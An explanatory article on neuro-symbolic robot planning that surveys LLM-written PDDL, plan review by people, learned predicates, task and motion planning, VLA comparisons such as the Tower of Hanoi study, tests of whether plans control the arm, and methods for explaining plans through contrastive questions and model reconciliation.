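Language models can also write PDDL from a description in ordinary language. Kamale and Berenson describe an early example, LLM+P (2023), in which a language model turns a request into a problem file, a classical planner solves it, and the model translates the plan back into ordinary language. A person still writes the domain file, so premise 2 depends on that person. Later systems had language models write the domain file too.

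Such a file can follow PDDL's grammar but have no solution, or its solution may do a different job from the one the user wanted. In Kamale and Berenson's engine maintenance example, the cap is on the engine at the start of an oil change and should be on it again at the end. If the file describes only where the cap is, the goal is already true and the planner returns an empty plan. The model has to invent a predicate for something no single image shows, such as whether the robot has opened the cap.

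The PDDL-ART system writes both files from one demonstration, a short description of the task and a list of action names. A parser then checks the grammar, and Fast Downward checks that a non-empty plan exists. The language model compares the initial state with the first image and the plan with the task description. The system then runs the plan in simulation and compares each action's preconditions and effects with the demonstration. The model can correct the files at each stage.

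The researchers tested GPT-5.5 on six engine and kitchen tasks, ten times each, and counted separately how often the files produced any plan and how often the plan matched the demonstrated task.

| Method, with GPT-5.5 | Finds a plan, per cent | Plan matches the task, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the PDDL once, without corrections | 82 | 55 |
| Corrects the files before execution | 97 | 77 |
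| Also corrects them after execution in simulation | 95 | 93 |
| Writes out its reasoning and plans directly, without PDDL | 92 | 78 |

Without corrections, 49 of the 60 attempts led to a plan, but only 33 plans matched the task. About a third of the plans were for the wrong job, and the planner's output would not have revealed this. The oil change had the worst results, with five of its ten attempts producing a plan, three of those plans empty and none of the five right. OpenAI's older model o3 matched the task in 28 per cent of its uncorrected attempts, so newer models are improving.

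The corrections before execution mostly fixed files that had no solution, and many plans were still wrong until the system ran them. Kamale and Berenson warn that the language model can also misjudge a predicate and introduce an error into a correct file. On the longest kitchen task, the final stage raised the share of matching plans from 60 to 90 per cent, but one attempt in ten no longer produced a plan.

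Even the 93 per cent figure measures something narrower than premise 2, because a plan can match the demonstration when a rule behind it is wrong. For example, if the cupboard was open in the demonstration, a file without the precondition open(cupboard) would pass all of these checks. The researchers say the files cover only the demonstrated task, and they leave reusable files to future work.

### What a person can catch before the robot moves

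Another safeguard is to have a person check the plan. Sangchai, Boonpun and colleagues (2025), in *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots*, built a robot arm that takes spoken instructions. A person wrote the domain file in advance, and a language model writes only the problem file. Fast Downward finds a plan, and before the arm acts, the user can approve the plan or ask for changes, such as swapping the order of two actions.

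The researchers credit the PDDL with making this review possible, but the user reviews the plan, not the PDDL. They also built a version where the language model plans directly by choosing from a fixed set of tools, and users can review its plans in the same way. That version succeeded in all its trials on 13 tasks, compared with 91 per cent for the PDDL version, whose failures were often caused by invalid PDDL from the model. The researchers did not measure how many mistakes users caught.

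The cup errand gives some idea of what a reviewer could catch from the plan alone.

| Mistake in the PDDL files | What a reviewer would notice in the plan |
|---|---|
| The goal mentions the kettle instead of the cup | The wrong object |
| Taking a cup requires the kettle to be off | An unexplained step that switches off the kettle |
| Taking a cup does not require an open cupboard, and the door is closed | A missing step, if the reviewer knows the door is closed |
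| The same mistake, but the door is open today | Nothing, because the plan is right |
| Taking a cup does not remove the fact that it is in the cupboard | Nothing until a later errand, when the planner may send the robot to the cupboard for a cup that is no longer there |

Reviewing the plan works well for catching mistakes about what the user wants, because the user knows that best, but it works badly for mistakes in the rules, which may not affect the plan under review. Catching those requires reading the domain file, which few residents could do.

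A sensible division of labour would have an engineer read the domain file once and the resident approve each plan. Sangchai and colleagues' arrangement allows this because their domain file stays the same across tasks. A system like PDDL-ART writes a new domain file for each task, so the engineer would have to read every one.

### Readable names and useful predicates

A program that selects predicates for planning can choose differently named predicates for the same concept. Athalye and colleagues trained their method on three versions of a simulated burger-making task, each of which required a predicate for an empty hand. The method kept empty_hands0 in the first version, a numerical test that is true when the reading for the robot's fingers is at most 0.5 in the second, and clear5, applied to the robot, in the third.

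The third choice is the most misleading. The researchers had already supplied a predicate called Clear, which means that nothing is on top of an object. The learned rule for picking up lettuce requires both Clear(robot) and clear5(robot), so an explanation based on that rule would list "the robot was clear" twice as the reason the robot could pick up the lettuce.

In a simulated kitchen, the system kept only one predicate, that a burner's z value, which usually stands for height, is greater than 1.59. According to the learned rules, turning the knob makes this true, and the kettle then boils once the robot pushes it onto the burner. The rules are good enough for planning, but a person who asked why the robot had turned the knob would be told that it makes z greater than 1.59.

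The planning score rewards predicates that get consistent labels and help the planner. It doesn't measure whether a person would understand them, so any readability has to come from the candidate predicates. A finger sensor gives steadier readings than a VLM's judgement of an image, which may be why the numerical test was selected in one version of the task.

Reasoning shortcuts are unlikely to affect visual predicates because the VLM fixes their meanings. But the program can still use a predicate for something its name does not suggest. With clear5, the VLM's answers about whether the robot was "clear" happened to track whether its hand was empty, which was enough for planning.

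An engineer who notices this can show people the label "hand empty" instead. The question to the VLM has to keep its original wording, because a new wording might change the answers. Relabeling works only if the predicate matches a concept people already have, as a finger reading of at most 0.5 does. Many of LatPlan's 200 bits may not match any such concept.

It is unclear whether readable predicates make robots worse at planning, because none of these studies compared named and unnamed symbols on the same tasks. Liang and colleagues' predicates did about as well as hand-designed ones, so readability probably does little harm when the task is to stack blocks or fill cups. It may do more harm when success depends on exact positions. In the juicer task, the VLM could not tell whether a cup was under the right valve, however the researchers phrased the predicate, so they eventually marked the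 two areas on the table.

Liang and colleagues list interpretability among the benefits of their method, but their experiments measure solved tasks and planning effort. No one in these studies had to read a learned action model and find its mistakes. The length of the models gives a rough idea of the work involved. An engineer could check the table-wiping model, with its six learned predicates and five rules, in a few minutes, and would probably notice the mistaken rule that picking up one object clears the table. The third burger model has 17 rules, and LatPlan's file for the tile puzzle has up to 400 actions with no words in them.

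## Learned skills beneath the plan

An engineer cannot tell how a robot's arm will move by checking the rules in its action model. The rule for take(cup, cupboard) lists the facts that hold before and after the action, and a separate skill, often a neural network, produces the movement in between. Premise 3, that the plan governs what the robot does, fails if the arm cannot carry out a step or if the skill does something other than the step.

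### A jar in front of the cup

Suppose a large jar stands in front of the cup. The symbolic state is the same as without the jar, so the planner returns the usual plan to open the door, take the cup and place it on the table. A validator accepts the plan, but the gripper cannot reach past the jar.

A planning domain has the downward refinement property if a robot can physically carry out every valid plan. More exactly, for every valid plan a₁, …, aₙ there must be movements m₁, …, mₙ, where each mᵢ carries out aᵢ without a collision and starts where the previous movement ended. *Using VLM Reasoning to Constrain Task and Motion Planning* (Yan, Mengdibayev et al., 2025) traces the idea to work by Bacchus and Yang in the early 1990s.

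The property often fails because predicates leave out geometry. The fact in(cup, cupboard) is true whether the cup stands at the front of the shelf or behind the jar. Steps can also interfere. In one of Yan and colleagues' tests, a robot must pack a container so that the lid fits, and a careless early placement can make the last step impossible.

Task and motion planning deals with this by combining the symbolic planner with a motion planner, a program that searches for collision-free paths. Some systems, such as PDDLStream, sample possible grasps and paths before symbolic planning begins, so the planner uses only actions the arm can perform. This wastes computation on objects the plan never touches, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of objects.

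Other systems plan first and learn from failures. *An Anytime Hierarchical Approach for Stochastic Task and Motion Planning* (2021) describes an arm that must pick up a red object surrounded by others. Every path to it hits something, so the software records which object obstructs the path as a new symbolic condition and plans again. *Interleaving Scheduling and Motion Planning with Incremental Learning* (2026) uses a similar method, in which the motion planner reports the objects that blocked the paths it tried.

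In the cup errand, such a system would add the fact obstructs(jar, cup) and a condition that nothing obstructs an item the robot takes. The new plan has five steps:

1. open-door(cupboard)
2. take(jar, cupboard)
3. place(jar, table)
4. take(cup, cupboard)
5. place(cup, table)

When asked why it moved the jar, the robot can answer that the jar was blocking the cup. A cruder method, which Yan and colleagues used as a baseline, only forbids the failed action in the state where it failed. With this method, the planner might still move the jar, but the log would record only that taking the cup had failed. The recorded obstruction can also be false, because motion planners usually try random movements until a time limit and can miss a narrow path.

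Yan and colleagues try to prevent the failures. They give a VLM an image of an example scene, the positions and sizes of its objects and the PDDL files, and ask it what could go wrong. The VLM writes constraints as a short program. In one example, the program forbids taking things out of closed containers, a condition missing from the learned rule for take in the previous section. On a task about rearranging blocks in a narrow shelf, constraints written from a single three-block problem worked for all 30 test problems, which had up to eight blocks.

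Task and motion planning makes premise 3 more likely to hold because software checks a path for each step before the arm moves. This method needs an accurate three-dimensional model of the scene, which simulators provide but a household robot would have to estimate from its cameras.

### The Tower of Hanoi comparison

A learned skill replaces the motion planner with a neural network trained on demonstrations. Nothing then guarantees that the movement will succeed, so it matters how reliable the skills are and how closely they follow the plan. Duggan and colleagues' paper for the robotics conference ICRA 2026 provides the most direct comparison with VLAs.

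They simulated the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with coloured blocks in place of discs and three areas of a table in place of rods. A robot arm had to move a stack from the left area to the right, one block at a time, without placing a larger block on a smaller one. They tested three systems:

- A VLA, fine-tuned from π0, received only the command "Play Towers of Hanoi".
- A second fine-tuned copy of π0 received the steps of an optimal plan one at a time, as commands such as "Pick the blue block".
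- The neuro-symbolic system used a PDDL planner and a separate learned skill for each type of action.

The results are averages over 50 attempts.

| | VLA alone | VLA with planned commands | Planner with learned skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single move, success | 87% | 59.6% | 99% |
| Three blocks, success | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Four blocks, success | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Training time | 40 h 26 min | 39 h 42 min | 34 min |
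| Training energy | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ | 0.85 MJ |
| Energy per three-block attempt | 7.96 kJ | 6.94 kJ | 0.83 kJ |

Training the first VLA used about 19 kilowatt-hours, compared with roughly a quarter of a kilowatt-hour for the neuro-symbolic system. The VLA figures cover only fine-tuning and exclude the much larger job of pretraining π0.

The VLAs learned from 300 demonstrations, half of them complete three-block games. The neuro-symbolic system learned from 50 demonstrations of moving single blocks, none of which showed a complete game. People labelled the state transitions in those 50 demonstrations, and a solver derived the PDDL rules from the labelled transitions. No system trained on a four-block game.

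All three systems received images from the same two cameras and readings of the arm's position. The neuro-symbolic system passed the images to a trained object detector, which estimated where the blocks were. But a user gave the system the starting arrangement and the goal, so it did not have to work out the symbolic state from the images. The study therefore tests premise 3 but largely assumes premise 1.

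The three-block result says less about planning than it first appears to. The puzzle takes seven moves. If each move succeeds independently with the probability in the first row, the chance of completing all seven is

0.87⁷ ≈ 0.38 for the VLA alone

0.99⁷ ≈ 0.93 for the planner with learned skills

These figures are close to the measured 34 and 95 per cent, so the difference in single-move reliability could account for nearly all of the gap. Duggan and colleagues also attribute most of the VLA's failures to imprecise movement. The calculation is rough because the VLA's failures clustered in the first few moves.

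The four-block puzzle takes 15 moves, and the same calculation gives the VLA a 12 per cent chance of solving it. The VLA failed all 50 attempts, which imprecision alone is unlikely to explain. It appeared to repeat the three-block routine.

The VLA that received planned commands is the most informative case for premise 3. The first block has to go to the middle area in the four-block puzzle, but to the right in the three-block puzzle. In the four-block puzzle, the VLA received the correct command to place the block in the middle, but the arm carried it towards the right. The block landed in the middle only when the gripper accidentally released it on the way. An explanation based on the correct plan would therefore have misdescribed what the arm was doing.

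Duggan and colleagues had not expected this VLA to do worse than the one without a plan, and suggest that the variety of commands in its training made its movements less precise. A setting in the standard fine-tuning software also applied a conversion that did not suit their data. When they turned it off, the overall pattern did not change.

The puzzle is a nearly ideal case for a planner because its four blocks have only 81 legal arrangements. The margin would probably be smaller in a kitchen.

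### Newer results on long tasks

Newer VLAs still struggle with the puzzle. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the four-disc version on a physical arm in *Vector-Quantized World Model*. π0.5, the successor to π0, made 100 per cent progress on single moves but only 23 per cent on the full puzzle, even after training on complete solutions. Cosmos Policy, a model built on video prediction, reached 76 per cent. When trained only on recordings of up to five moves, the two models reached 3 and 5 per cent respectively.

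Xu and colleagues' own system reached 100 per cent after learning from short recordings. It selects a limited set of recorded camera images as its states, without using named predicates. It learns which states can follow which, then searches for the shortest path from the current image to the goal image. A learned controller steers the arm from each state to the next.

This weakens the case that readable rules explain why the neuro-symbolic system succeeded in Duggan and colleagues' study. Search over discrete states may matter more, whether or not anyone can read the states. A person could look at the images in Xu and colleagues' plan and see where each disc will go, much as with LatPlan, but the system has no preconditions that could serve as reasons for its actions.

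Xu and colleagues also tackle downward refinement, by choosing states that the controller can reliably move between. In simulation, this raised peak success to about 90 per cent, from 40 per cent when they grouped images by similarity. A person who writes predicates usually picks distinctions that matter to people, which may not match what the arm can do.

Step-by-step commands can help a VLA, contrary to what Duggan and colleagues found. *Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes an agent that calls a VLA for one step at a time, checks the result and repeats failed steps. The agent averaged a 58.3 per cent success rate across three real-robot tasks, compared with 16.7 per cent for a fine-tuned π0.5 working alone. Whether a VLA follows a plan probably depends heavily on how its developers train it to respond to commands.

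### Restricting a skill or prompting it

In Duggan and colleagues' neuro-symbolic system, the plan restricts what the arm can do. The planner selects a skill, and software passes that skill only the positions of the objects involved in the current step, measured from the gripper. A skill for picking up the blue block receives no information about the red block, so it will not reach for the red one unless the detector confuses the two.

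The same filter would cause trouble in the cupboard, because the skill for taking the cup would receive the cup's position but not the jar's. The gripper could then knock the jar over on its way. The filter would let the plan determine which object the arm reaches for, but it would also leave out everything the plan does not mention.

A plan has less control over the arm when it only prompts a VLA. The VLA receives the current step as a sentence alongside the camera images, but nothing ensures that the sentence affects its actions.

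*NS-VLA* describes a system of this second type. A fixed grammar splits an instruction into steps of seven kinds, such as pick, place and close. It splits the instruction to put a black bowl in a drawer and close it into picking up the bowl, placing it in the drawer and closing the drawer. The VLA receives the original instruction followed by the current step. A pointer moves to the next step only if a trained classifier judges the current one complete and, for steps that involve grasping, the gripper's readings are consistent with that judgment. For example, a pick counts as complete only while the gripper is closing and something holds its fingers apart.

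The pointer gives an engineer a readable record of progress, and the gripper check makes it much more accurate. With the check, 68.2 per cent of the pointer's advances came after the corresponding simulator event or shortly before it, compared with 23.2 per cent without. The record is still wrong fairly often, and opening, closing and pushing have no gripper check.

The plan seems to matter more during training, when the VLA learns from demonstrations divided into steps, than when the robot acts. On long tasks, the full system succeeded in 40.6 per cent of attempts. Removing the plan and the pointer to the current step at run time lowered this to 38 per cent, while removing the step-by-step instructions from the system altogether lowered it to zero.

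An example in *NS-VLA* shows that a robot can do things its plan doesn't include. When the researchers reworded the drawer instruction, the grammar produced only two steps, picking up the bowl and placing it. The robot still completed the task, which includes closing the drawer, presumably because the VLA also received the full instruction. The user got the right result, but the plan contains no step that explains why the robot closed the drawer.

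*NS-VLA* and its competitors trained on only five demonstrations per task, which largely explains their low success rates. *S²-VLA* (2026) describes a VLA that reaches 96.4 per cent success on the same long tasks, so a VLA can do well on them without an explicit plan.

Chavan and colleagues go further in separating the plan from the movement. For each step, their task graph stores an instruction, the conditions that must hold first, the signs of success and failure that a camera can check, and whether the robot or a person should do it. In their example, the robot uncovers a board, a person sprays it, and the robot can start wiping once the cameras detect the spray. The graph restricts the order of the steps, but the vision-language-action model (VLA) still receives each step as an instruction.

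The researchers have not yet evaluated the whole pipeline. Their first experiment tested whether a VLA, fine-tuned from π0.5 to handle instruments, puts things in the right container. The instruction mentioned only the "highlighted" destination, and a ring drawn on the camera image showed which container that was. The robot chose correctly in all 10 ambiguous placements with the ring and in 5 of 10 without it, the rate expected from guessing between two containers. The researchers caution that they have not shown that the ring can direct the arm to places absent from the training data.

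### Changing the plan to see whether the robot changes

An engineer can test whether a plan controls a robot's actions by replacing one step with a different one. Removing part of the plan shows only whether the robot needs that part. For example, with a cup and a glass side by side in an open cupboard, the engineer could change take(cup, cupboard) to take(glass, cupboard) and leave everything else the same. If the hand goes to the glass, the plan determines which object the robot takes. If it still goes to the cup, something else determines the choice, such as the original request or patterns learned in training.

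Foutter and colleagues give a formal version for VLAs that write out their reasoning. Let *o* be the camera image, *z* the last step of the written reasoning and *a* the movement. If someone overwrites *z* with *z′*, a faithful model must satisfy

p(a | do(z = z′), o) = p(a | z′)

where "do" marks a value set from outside. In their example, changing the written decision from keeping the lane to turning right must make the car turn right, whatever the image suggested before. This condition is too strict for a robot arm, which needs the image to find the glass. A reasonable version for the kitchen is that the plan should settle which object the arm moves and where it puts it, while the camera may settle the path.

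In *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on a system they built from π0.5. One part of the system writes a plan as a series of target arm positions, each with a gripper state and a duration. Another part, which also has access to the images and the instruction, turns each target into movement. The researchers erased each target by replacing it with the arm's current position, so the plan amounted to staying put.

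Erasing the targets in the plan barely changed the arm's movements. The system starts from random noise, so it moves slightly differently each time. Erasing the targets changed the movements only 0.6 per cent as much as new noise did, while swapping the main camera image changed them 2.81 times as much as new noise. With the targets erased, success on 500 attempts at long tasks stayed at 91 per cent. A person reading the plan would have seen sensible targets that had almost no effect on the arm's path.

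The researchers then retrained the system so that the target fed into every layer of the movement network. At first, the arm followed the targets closely but made much less use of the camera to correct itself, and success fell to 15 per cent. Adding noise to the targets during training fixed this, and the final version succeeded 96.2 per cent of the time. Erasing the targets now lowered success by 7.4 points, so the plan had gained some influence, but the robot still completed almost nine in ten tasks without it.

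These plans consist of numbers rather than facts such as holding(cup), but a symbolic step given to a VLA as text could have just as little effect. The test is easy to run in a simulator. A high success rate is no substitute for it, because the system with the ineffective plan also had a high success rate.

Engineers can also make a robot follow its plan more closely after training. Wu and colleagues' method simulates several possible movements and executes the one that best fits the written plan. It did up to 15 per cent better than earlier methods on tasks that combine familiar skills in new ways. A VLM that checks each action's effects can detect that the robot is holding a glass instead of a cup, but only after the robot has picked it up.

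### Symbols inside a VLA

Another way to get symbols from a VLA is to look for them inside the network. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict facts about objects and actions from OpenVLA's internal activity during simulated pick-and-place tasks. The probes were more than 90 per cent accurate in most layers. The researchers had expected facts about objects to appear in earlier layers than facts about actions, but found no such pattern.

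A symbolic control program uses facts from the probes to monitor the robot as it works. A similar monitor in the kitchen might report holding(cup) during the errand without a separate VLM check.

A probe reads these symbols from the network's activity, whereas the planner uses its facts to make decisions. The probe may accurately detect whether the arm holds a cup even if the network doesn't use that information to choose its next movement, because some other quantity, such as task progress, could drive both the movement and the probe's accuracy. A better test would be to change the activity that corresponds to holding(cup) and watch the arm. Grant and colleagues showed that researchers can intervene in this way by injecting activity that made an arm repeat a recorded task, though they replaced the activity as a whole rather than changing a single fact.

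### Does movement need an explanation?

Even when a plan passes the replacement test, the skills beneath it remain opaque because the network that moves the hand has no readable steps. Critics can therefore object that a neuro-symbolic robot's explanations cover its easy decisions, while its physical control, where many failures occur, is as hard to interpret as before.

Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues reply in *Explaining Explaining* that physical movement does not need this kind of explanation, and that it would be "pointless to ask a robot exactly how it extends its ...". They think people want explanations of things such as how a robot interpreted a request or why it made a decision. They therefore consider neural networks a good choice for motor control and the early stages of perception. They accept that developers may want explanations of these too, but treat that as a separate concern.

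Their demonstration follows this division. Two simulated robots, a drone and a ground vehicle, search an apartment for lost keys. On-screen panels show how each robot interpreted the request, what it still needs to know and why it asks a question. They don't show how the networks control movement or how the robots search each area.

The reply is convincing for movements that go as expected. People who are handed a cup of tea don't usually ask which joint turned first. People can't describe how they control their own muscles either, yet they trust one another to carry tea.

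Suppose the robot spills the tea on the carpet on the way to the table. Its records still list the errand as a success, because holding(cup) was true until the robot put the cup down, on(cup, table) is true now, and no predicate covers the tea. If a resident asks why the robot spilled the tea, it cannot find the reason in its plan.

The resident wants to know whether the robot moved too fast, tilted the cup, or hit a chair, and whether it will happen again, not what the joint angles were. Nirenburg and colleagues hold that people need explanations of what they want explained, so by their own criterion this movement needs an explanation.

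Nirenburg and colleagues could answer that the mistake belongs to the reasoning layer, because a robot should know that a full cup has to stay upright. An engineer could add the predicate full(x) and a separate skill for carrying full cups slowly. If the robot misclassified a full cup as empty and spilled the tea, it could explain that it used the normal skill because it had recorded the cup as empty. This would be a good explanation that identifies the fact to correct. But this approach works only for accidents that someone foresaw, and the slow skill could still tilt the cup.

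An easier measure is to record the movement itself. If the robot logs the cup's tilt, its speed and the force on the gripper, a program can report that the cup tilted 40 degrees as the arm turned towards the table. People usually explain their own spills in about this much detail, for example by saying that they turned too quickly. The resident can then ask the robot to carry tea more slowly, without anyone having to understand the network.

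An engineer trying to prevent another spill can see from the log what happened, but not why the network tilted the cup. The demonstrations may have included only empty cups, or the network may have learned a path that suited a different table. Finding out may require new tests, more training data or the kind of internal analysis that researchers have only begun to apply to VLAs.

How much an engineer can explain also depends on what information the skill received. If the arm had knocked over a glass beside the cup, and the skill had received only the cup's position, the engineer could say with confidence that the glass did not affect the choice of path. With a VLA that receives the whole image, the engineer could not rule out that the network had detected the glass and chosen that path anyway.

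## Explanations drawn from a plan, and what people make of them

Premise 4 requires that the person who asked for an explanation can understand it. Otherwise the explanation fails, even when the robot's facts and rules are right and its arm follows the plan. Few people want to hear the full log of a cup errand, so a program has to find the part of the plan that answers their question.

A robot can answer some questions using only the plan it already has. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026), a review of robots that explain themselves, places "Why are you going to do it?" in this group. To answer "Why did you do this instead of that?", the robot also has to work out what would have happened if it had acted differently.

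### Why this step?

In the cup errand, the causal link from open-door to take explains why the robot opened the cupboard. In *Integrated Commonsense Reasoning and Deep Learning for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics*, Mota, Sridharan and Leonardis describe a procedure that finds such reasons automatically. Their program looks at the actions that came after the step and lists the conditions that would have made each one impossible. It keeps any condition that held just before the step but not just after it.

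The robot cannot perform take(cup, cupboard) while the cupboard is closed, and open-door changes the cupboard from closed to open. If a person asks why it opened the door, the robot can therefore answer that it had to take the cup and the cupboard was closed. If the person keeps asking why, the robot can answer that it took the cup because it had to place it on the table, and that it placed it there because that was the goal the person had set.

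The procedure can miss a step that does only part of a job. Suppose the cupboard has two latches, and the rule for opening the door depends only on whether the cupboard is latched. Undoing the first latch leaves the cupboard latched, so the program would find no reason for that step, even though the robot had to do it.

### Why not something else?

People who ask why a robot did something often have an alternative in mind, which researchers call the foil. A contrastive explanation compares what the robot did with the foil. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats the question as an extra constraint on the planning problem. The planner solves the constrained problem, and a program compares the new plan with the original.

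Sarwar's doctoral thesis, *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2025), applies the same idea to problems with continuous quantities as well as discrete steps. Its framework handles questions about replacing one action with another, leaving an action out, doing it earlier or later, and doing it fewer times.

In PDDL, an engineer can force an action into the plan by adding a new predicate that only this action makes true, then adding that predicate to the goal. To rule out an action, the engineer only has to delete it from the file.

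Suppose a resident asks the robot for any cup. One cup is behind the jar in the cupboard, and another is in the dishwasher. The robot moves the jar and brings the cup from the cupboard, and the resident asks why it did not use the one in the dishwasher. To answer, software runs the planner again with the requirement that the robot take the cup from the dishwasher.

| | Robot's plan | Forced alternative |
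|---|---|---|
| 1 | open-door(cupboard) | open-door(dishwasher) |
| 2 | take(jar, cupboard) | take(cup-2, dishwasher) |
| 3 | place(jar, table) | place(cup-2, table) |
| 4 | take(cup-1, cupboard) | |
| 5 | place(cup-1, table) | |

The alternative is two steps shorter, so the robot had no good reason for its choice. This can easily happen with a planner that stops at the first valid plan. The robot can use the shorter plan next time, unless the cups in the dishwasher are dirty. In that case, the resident's question would have exposed a gap in the action model, because the kitchen file has no predicate for clean cups.

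Sometimes the forced alternative has no solution. If the resident asks why the robot did not put the cup on the counter for a moment, the planner finds no plan that does this and reaches the goal. In the kitchen file, the take action only removes objects from containers, so the robot could never pick the cup up again. A resident who has seen the robot pick things up from counters would know that the file lacks an action.

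*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) produces contrastive answers without planning again. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents choose among ready-made options in a tree of goals, similar to the task trees of hierarchical planners. In one example, an agent can get coffee from the kitchen, which requires a staff card, from a colleague's office, or from a shop. A full explanation of why it fetched its own staff card has six parts, including that the colleague, Ann, was out and that the agent preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

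If someone asks why the agent fetched its own card instead of borrowing one, the program gives only the two reasons that bear on that choice, which are that the agent had a card and that it preferred using its own. In 1,000 randomly generated trees, the median length of these contrastive explanations stayed about the same as full explanations grew beyond ten parts.

### Why can't you?

If the cupboard has a child lock and no action in the file can undo it, the planner can prove that the robot cannot fetch the cup, but the proof alone does not give a useful reason. A program could look for one by adding missing facts to the initial state, one at a time, until the planner finds a plan. Adding unlocked(cupboard) works, but so does adding on(cup, table). The second fact produces the explanation "I can't put the cup on the table because it isn't on the table", which is correct but useless, so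 designers have to restrict which facts may count as reasons.

Sarwar's thesis offers a way around this by splitting an unsolvable task at waypoints that every route to the goal must pass through. In the kitchen, these waypoints, called landmarks, are open(cupboard), holding(cup) and on(cup, table). The robot cannot reach even the first, so the program can check what open-door requires and find that the door is locked.

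When someone requests a single action, the robot only has to find the rule that forbids it. In one test by Mota and colleagues, a person told a simulated robot to put a pitcher on a rubber duck. The robot had learned that objects are unstable on top of irregular surfaces, so it did not do so. Asked why, it answered, "Because the duck has an irregular surface."

A planner's failure does not always mean that a task is impossible. Sarwar notes that for problems with continuous quantities, no general method can always decide whether a plan exists. PDDL also treats missing facts as false, which can make an ordinary errand look impossible. If the camera missed a cup, a resident might conclude that the cup is lost. The logic that Mota and colleagues use distinguishes unknown facts from false ones, so a robot like theirs could answer that it does not know where the cup is.

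### What the listener already believes

All of these answers cite the robot's own rules and facts. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) call this a "soliloquy" and consider it inadequate when the listener's picture of the robot differs from the robot's own model. Their example is Fetch, a wheeled robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Someone who does not know this will think the tucking is a wasted step. The shortest useful explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm.

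The method, called model reconciliation, looks for the smallest change to the listener's picture that makes the robot's plan sensible. Let M_R be the robot's model, M_H the listener's picture of it, and π a plan that has the lowest possible cost in M_R. An explanation is a set of changes that turns M_H into a new picture M′, and it is complete if

C(π, M′) = C*(M′)

Here C(π, M′) is the cost of the robot's plan π in the listener's updated model M′, and C*(M′) is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. Every change to the listener's model must agree with the robot's model, so the robot cannot justify its plan with invented facts. The search program starts from the listener's original model, makes one change at a time, and stops when no other plan has a lower cost than the robot's. The smallest set of changes that achieves this is a minimally complete explanation.

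In the cup errand, suppose each step costs 1 and the resident's picture differs from the robot's model in three ways.

| | Robot's model | Resident's picture |
|---|---|---|
| Cupboard door | Closed | Open |
| Opening a door | Requires an empty hand | Possible with a full hand |
| Spare cup | In the dishwasher | On a shelf |

As the resident understands it, the robot could take the cup and place it on the table in two steps, so its three-step plan looks wasteful. Correcting the first row makes three steps the minimum, so the minimally complete explanation is that the cupboard was closed.

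Chakraborti and colleagues compare this with two simpler methods. Listing every difference always works, but the resident would also hear about the spare cup. If the list included only differences in the actions that the plan uses, the resident would learn that opening a door requires an empty hand. But the resident would still believe the door was open, so the plan would still look wasteful.

A minimal explanation can stop working when the person learns something else. Suppose the resident later discovers that the cupboard has a serving hatch at the back and assumes the robot could have reached through it. The robot's plan looks wasteful again until the robot adds that the hatch is locked. Chakraborti and colleagues define a stricter kind of explanation that stays sufficient whatever other differences the person learns about, though it usually has to include more information.

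The method assumes that the robot has the person's mental model as a PDDL file, although in practice it would have to learn that model, and that the person is as good as the planner at finding an optimal plan. Several explanations may also tie for smallest. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, cites work in which people valued some of these more than others, although they were equivalent in theory.

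A more serious risk is that the robot's own model is wrong. If the cupboard is open, as the resident believes, but the vision network classified it as closed, model reconciliation would produce the explanation that the cupboard was closed. A resident who accepted this would replace a true belief with a false one. Chakraborti and colleagues allow the person to dispute the explanation and have the robot's model corrected, which would catch the error if the resident trusts what they saw over what the robot reports.

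*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up to a paper with the same main title, tested whether people explain plans this way themselves. Participants played a robot inside a damaged building and had to justify its route to a teammate by marking changes on the teammate's outdated map. Each explained 12 plans. The 12 people who only had to show that the route was correct and the best available mostly marked every difference. Of the 10 who also had to use as little information as possible, most gave minimally complete explanations.

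Participants mostly agreed that map changes were necessary to explain their routes, but they were less sure the changes were sufficient, and many added written comments. The sample was small and came from one university. The experiment was about how people produce explanations, so it does not show how well listeners understand them.

### A robot that answers questions on request

Mota and colleagues' system answers most of these kinds of question on a physical robot, a Baxter with cameras on its grippers that arranges objects on a table. Software extracts the objects, their sizes and surfaces, and relations such as "above" and "behind" from the images. Facts that are very likely, for example with a probability of at least 0.9, enter a logic program as certain. The program plans and draws conclusions, and it can use default assumptions, such as that large objects on small ones are unstable.

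When the robot has to judge whether a stack is stable or an object is partly hidden, it tries the logic program first. If that gives no answer, or a wrong answer on a training example, the program picks out the relevant part of the image and a deep network makes the judgement.

The robot also learns new rules when an action has an unexpected result. It simulates that action in many starting states and builds a decision tree that separates the cases that go as expected from those that do not. It then reads rules from the branches, for example that it cannot pick up an object with another on top.

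To explain a belief, the program finds the rule that produced it, then the facts that satisfied the rule, then the rules behind those facts, until it reaches something the robot did or observed. A person asked the robot why it had not picked up a green cylinder at step 5, and it answered that a white cube was on top. When asked why it believed that, it answered that it had put the cube there at step 4. When a belief came from the camera, the robot answered only that it had observed it. If several chains of rules support the same belief, the program picks one at random.

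Mota and colleagues set up 40 arrangements of real objects with five goals each and asked the robot four questions about each plan, 800 in all. In the table, precision is the share of facts in the robot's answers that belonged there, and recall is the share of the required facts that the robot included. The researchers removed some of the robot's rules and tested it with and without the rules it had learned to replace them.

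| Question, real objects | Precision without learned rules | Precision with them | Recall without learned rules | Recall with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was the plan? | 79% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Why did you do X? | 76% | 95% | 67% | 95% |
| Why did you not do X? | 97% | 97% | 64% | 100% |
| Why did you believe Y? | 97% | 99% | 96% | 100% |

Results on simulated scenes were similar. The learned rules also improved the robot's decisions. Without them, 49 per cent of its plans for the real objects failed to reach the goal, and with them none failed.

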